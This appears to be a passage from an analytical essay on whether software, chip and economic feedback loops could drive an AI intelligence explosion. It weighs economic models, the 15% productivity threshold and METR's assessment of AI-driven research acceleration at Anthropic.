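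Gundlach and colleagues got different results when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM for a modest performance target and 29 times as efficient for a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the amount of computation that developers used in 2023, they estimated that even an early form of the transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

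The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training data. This gain also increased with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The reconstructed total is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, somewhat less than the 2.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues quote from the study for frontier models.

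The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, so a small error in the measured trend would change the result considerably. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and scaffolding, which may depend on scale differently. But the transformer's advantage already grew with scale among the small models, so that finding doesn't rest on the extrapolation alone.

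If it is right, part of what looks like software progress comes from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models that all use the same algorithm, mixture of experts, and differ only in the amount of computation. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not grow when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those. Like the growing supply of chips for experiments, this effect may make historical estimates of the software loop's strength too high.

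Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with an extreme model, in which an AI's capability is its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With a training compute of 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If training compute then doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000, because the extra compute also lets the company use more of the algorithmic improvements it has already found.

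A shortage of chips would also make such algorithms harder to discover. An idea that works well only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so an AI system might come up with the successor to the transformer and discard it.

However, if researchers favoured such algorithms only because they expected more chips, an AI that had to improve itself with a fixed supply would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do. Software progress would then slow rather than stop, but there is little evidence about how much these methods could achieve.

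### The weak-link argument

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Production requires many tasks, so the ones that improve slowest, the weak links, limit total output. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output grows by a factor of

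(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share of all cognitive work, would raise output by 18%. Even infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would raise output only about 3.6-fold.

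They cite the history of computers as evidence for a value below one. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

The main reply is that the tasks that hold a project back change as AI improves. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI does half of the work instantly, the project takes 50 days, and further improvement at those tasks saves no time. But if better AI also takes over enough of the remaining work to leave people only ten days of it, the project is ten times as fast as it was originally. If people have only one day of work left, it is 100 times as fast.

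*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of AI research. In the model, better technology provides more AI labour for the same computation and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks are complements, the first effect alone reaches a limit, but the second keeps raising that limit.

Jones and Tonetti's own historical analysis gives this reply some support. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, rather than from improving machines at the same tasks. In their model of the future, automation also produces ideas that lead to further automation.

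The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast the weak links will disappear. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once AI has automated the last weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to Jones, forecasts earlier automation and annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

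An AI company needs far fewer kinds of work than an economy does, and most of that work happens on computers. AI could therefore automate all the research tasks at such a company while people still rewired old buildings and ran kindergartens. So AI capabilities could take off quickly while the economy grows slowly, at least for a while.

But the reply works much better for human labour than for experimental compute. Automating more tasks removes the need for people, but experiments still need chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately leaves experimental compute out of its model, so it cannot show that automation would remove this bottleneck too.

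### What happens to Cotton-Barratt's two claims?

If the components are strong complements, a single component is unlikely to outpace the others for long. It may improve quickly at first, but as it gets ahead, its effect on the whole shrinks, its feedback loop weakens, and the slow component becomes more important. In the example of two equal processes, a 1% improvement in the neglected one raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start and by 0.91% after the other has become ten times more efficient. The two-loop model of software and chips assumed that such elasticities stay constant, which is reasonable only while both improve at similar rates.

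Complementarity also strengthens the claim that a blend is faster than any single mechanism, because modest progress in every component can beat much larger progress in one. For example, making both processes twice as efficient halves the total computation, which is better than making one of them ten times as efficient.

Complementarity could make a takeoff slow because it requires progress in every loop. Suppose software improves tenfold a year and chips 1.4-fold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is zero and the two start in balance, the combination improves only 1.4-fold a year, and most of the software progress has no effect until chips catch up. Improving both would still be faster than improving only one, since neither could achieve anything without the other. But the speed would depend on how quickly companies can make and install chips, including the physical delays.

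If software can easily substitute for chips, software could improve rapidly and chips would add little to the total gain. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is somewhat below one, software could improve rapidly for a while before chips limited further progress. A σ of 0.9 would leave room for a large software explosion before that point, while 0.3 would leave almost none. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are too uncertain to rule out either value.

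## Do current estimates show the loops compounding?

Two groups of economists tried to quantify these loops in 2026. Davidson and colleagues simulated a world in which AI does all software research, and their simulation reached a singularity within six years. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the software loop today has little more than half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The two results don't conflict, because only the first assumes that AI does all software research.

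### What if AI did all software research?

Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI automates all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. "Singularity" here means that quantities such as research labour and economic output go to infinity in finite time. In practice, it marks the point where the model stops making sense, after a period of extremely fast growth.

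Automating even 5% of chip research can make progress accelerate when the software loop alone falls just short. Suppose that each doubling of research labour brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and five doublings of chip performance. Fully automating software research contributes 0.8, which is below the 1 needed for acceleration. Automating 5% of chip research contributes another 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. By the adding rule, the total is 1.05, so progress accelerates.

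These returns are only illustrative. If each doubling of labour brought 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, software would accelerate even without gains from chips, and the 5% would only make the singularity come sooner. The model also includes the economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research.

The next table shows a single loop with no delays. Software efficiency triples every year at first and goes to infinity after exactly six years, which is a long time for a software explosion.

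| Year | Pace of progress (start = 1) | Software efficiency | Efficiency with steady tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.3x | 3x |
| 3 | 2 | 96x | 27x |
| 5 | 6 | 135,000x | 243x |

After a year, the accelerating loop is only about 11% ahead of steady growth, and its pace takes three years to double. A fab takes two to four years to build, so a takeoff on this schedule would give AI time to affect chip production as well as software.

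Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition, and as Chan and colleagues point out, we lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much they would slow everything else down.

### Which loops do other models leave out?

Davidson's earlier model, from *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), measures takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He gave even odds that this would take less than three years. In the model, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Investment, chip research and software research all raise effective compute, and AI speeds up the research as it takes over more of the tasks. The model's inputs predate reasoning models and coding agents, so its forecasts are out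 of date, but later models still use much of its structure.

GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates how much an economy should invest in chips and in hardware and software research to leave people best off over time. In the model, automation raises output, which pays for more investment, and the prospect of automation justifies investing before the gains arrive. Both effects strongly reinforce the economic loop. But the model assumes that investment is far-sighted and coordinated, while real investors disagree about what AI will earn and can lose patience.

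The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, concentrates on software. It separates coding from research taste (skill at choosing experiments) and includes the slowdown from a shortage of compute for experiments. However, it takes chip supply from a forecast that AI progress does not affect. It can therefore represent software improving faster than chip supply, but not the two speeding each other up.

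A fast takeoff in one of these models is weak evidence about a mixed takeoff, because a loop that the modellers left out doesn't affect the result, however strong it is in reality.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure current capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They then calculate how much a one-point gain would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

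The calculation estimates how a small improvement carries through the loop. Across models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. If better algorithms are as useful as more compute, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so a 1% increase in effort seems to raise efficiency by about 1% in the long run.

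For the improvement to lead to another of the same size, those 0.065 points of capability must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

To gauge the effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have made them more than nine times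 as productive.

### How reliable is the comparison?

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year from 2024, but also list others. The next table repeats their calculation with some of the others, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in efficiency from 1% more effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
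|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (initial training, frontier scale) | 0.83% | 18% |
| 3x (the estimate they use) | 1% | 15% |
| 3.5x (all stages of development) | 1.14% | 13% |
| 10x (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1% | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% is already enough to meet the threshold. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, effort may also be growing faster. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute it uses for internal coding suggests this. If efficiency and effort both grew tenfold, the threshold would return to 15%.

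Chan and colleagues cite estimates in which 1% more research labour yields 1.2% to 1.9% better software, depending on the field. Those estimates would put the threshold between 8% and 13%, but growth in compute may have inflated them too. They are also very uncertain, with 90% intervals that range from 0.4% to 3.2% across the three fields.

The 9% figure is also weak, and probably too high. It relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

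Staff are also only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of research spending, and each input's share of spending reflects its contribution, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

Spending data would allow a check that doesn't rely on surveys. An older study of the trade-off between training and running models implies that one more point of capability is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, a point adds only 1.5% to 3% to its research effort. Even at 30%, the company would have to spend half of its research budget on running them to reach the threshold. Almost no public data shows what share companies spend on this.

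The recent effect could, however, be much larger than the average over all 16 points. If the first seven points had no effect on productivity and the last nine produced the whole fourfold gain, the return on those nine would be 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

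The errors are large in both directions, so the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be reassuring. How quickly the return is rising matters more than its present level.

### What does revenue add?

The 15% threshold applies to software research on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula for the case where revenue pays for compute, but they leave estimating it to future work.

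A rough estimate shows how much it could matter. AI companies' revenues have typically grown about threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 7%. The table compares this with a case in which better models caused only half the growth. Both columns keep the 9% figure and assume that two thirds of research spending goes to compute.

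| Loop | Better models caused all revenue growth | Better models caused half |
|---|---|---|
| AI research with fixed chips | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Revenue that buys training compute | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Revenue that buys compute for research | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Total (threshold = 1) | 1.36 | 0.96 |

None of these loops reaches 1 by itself, but together they may, as we would expect from Cotton-Barratt's idea. The result is fragile, because using 3% per point instead of 9% lowers the totals to about 1.0 and 0.6.

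The calculation also applies to a single company that can buy chips without raising their price, which the whole industry can't do. It includes buying chips but not using AI to improve them, so the total doesn't measure the chip technology loop.

### How both results can be right

The simulation assumes that AI does all the software research, which has not happened yet. Under that assumption, 1% more AI labour means 1% more research labour. People still do much of the work, so the same gain in AI labour now adds far less. The simulation also includes automation outside software and the revenue it brings, both of which the 15% calculation leaves out.

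Today's software loop could therefore be too weak even if full automation would make it strong enough. Chan and colleagues take roughly this position, reading the 15% calculation as evidence that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. Neither result shows how long it will take to reach full automation, or whether the last few tasks will take much longer than the rest.

### Has AI progress sped up?

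If the loops are compounding, measures of capability should rise faster and faster. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Later figures, up to September 2026, show a similar pace of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

So the index began to rise faster once, in 2024, and has followed a straight line since, which is not self-sustaining acceleration. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index, so a straight line means that effective compute is growing at a constant percentage rate. The change in pace came at around the time developers began to train reasoning models, so reflection and finetuning together may explain it.

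Epoch AI's index covers models that outsiders can test. Companies use stronger models internally, and those may already be speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to look for this effect. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation and had access to staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

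According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, whose contribution grew over time, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People remained in charge and mainly used the models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further progress.

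This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said the exact amount is hard to tell, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis.

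The shape of the speed-up is also open to dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Only the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. There are few of them (the latest three finishing training between July and October 2026), so a few more data points could change the apparent trend considerably.

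An index built from benchmarks may also favour tasks whose results are easy to check, where Cunningham and colleagues expect the earliest gains. The index could then rise twice as fast as before while abilities that are harder to measure, such as judging which research direction is promising, improved at their old pace.

METR's estimate nevertheless goes further than Anthropic's earlier finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

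### Can a weak loop double the pace?

A twofold speed-up is consistent with the finding that the software loop is below the threshold, because a weak loop can still amplify progress from outside inputs.

Suppose a loop has a strength of 0.5, while hiring and chip purchases keep growing as before. Each unit of progress from these inputs brings another half unit through the loop, then a quarter, then an eighth. The total approaches two units, so the pace doubles and then stays there. In general, a loop of strength k eventually multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − k), if k is below one.

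A speed-up of 1.9 times corresponds to a strength of 0.47, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to strengths from 0.33 to 0.64. The 9% figure implies a strength of 0.56, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast. The two estimates are surprisingly close, given how rough both are.

However, the formula doesn't rule out a stronger loop. If the strength is already above one, the pace will also pass through 1.9 times its old level as it rises. If the loop remains weak, the speed-up levels off unless hiring or chip purchases grow faster, whereas a strong loop makes each generation of models arrive faster than the last even without that faster growth.

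Staff estimates of their own productivity gains look much larger than the measured speed-up. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

If people account for a third of research effort, a real 12-fold gain would raise total effort only 2.3-fold. Some of the gain may also not have shown up yet, because research done with the latest model can only improve later models. But people find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, so the change from 6 to 12 is more informative than either number.

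Forecasters had considered a large speed-up unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. A near doubling at one company within about a year makes a tripling by 2029 look considerably more likely, though the forecast was not about one company.

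### What the companies measure themselves

Other figures measure how much research AI does, which is easily confused with how much faster research has become. Chan and colleagues report two such figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. From March to August 2026, the share of research and development that AI did by itself, with people supervising only broadly, rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second figure.

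AI's share of the work rose 26-fold in five months, to 26%. That looks like compounding, but the share can't keep growing at that rate because it can't exceed 100%. It is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would be only 1.35 times as fast. The share could even rise without any speed-up if AI did the work as slowly as people but more cheaply.

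How well AI chooses what to do next may be a better indicator, because it would need this skill to run research alone. Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers at points where a project could go in different directions. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. These were single decisions within existing projects, so the result does not show that AI can set a research agenda.

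OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. Yet Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is a good reason not to judge progress by how much code AI writes. But research could be getting faster overall even if results on a set of hard tasks are flat, because AI may speed up the easier work around them.

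All these figures are self-reported except METR's assessment, which still relied on data that Anthropic supplied. None of the measurements separates the contributions of scaffolding, reflection, finetuning and chips. METR comes closest by ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the chips used to run experiments and AI researchers could still have contributed. The index combines all of these gains in one number, so if an internal model scores five points higher than the last one, the rise could come from better training data, more time to think or a better scaffold used to build it.
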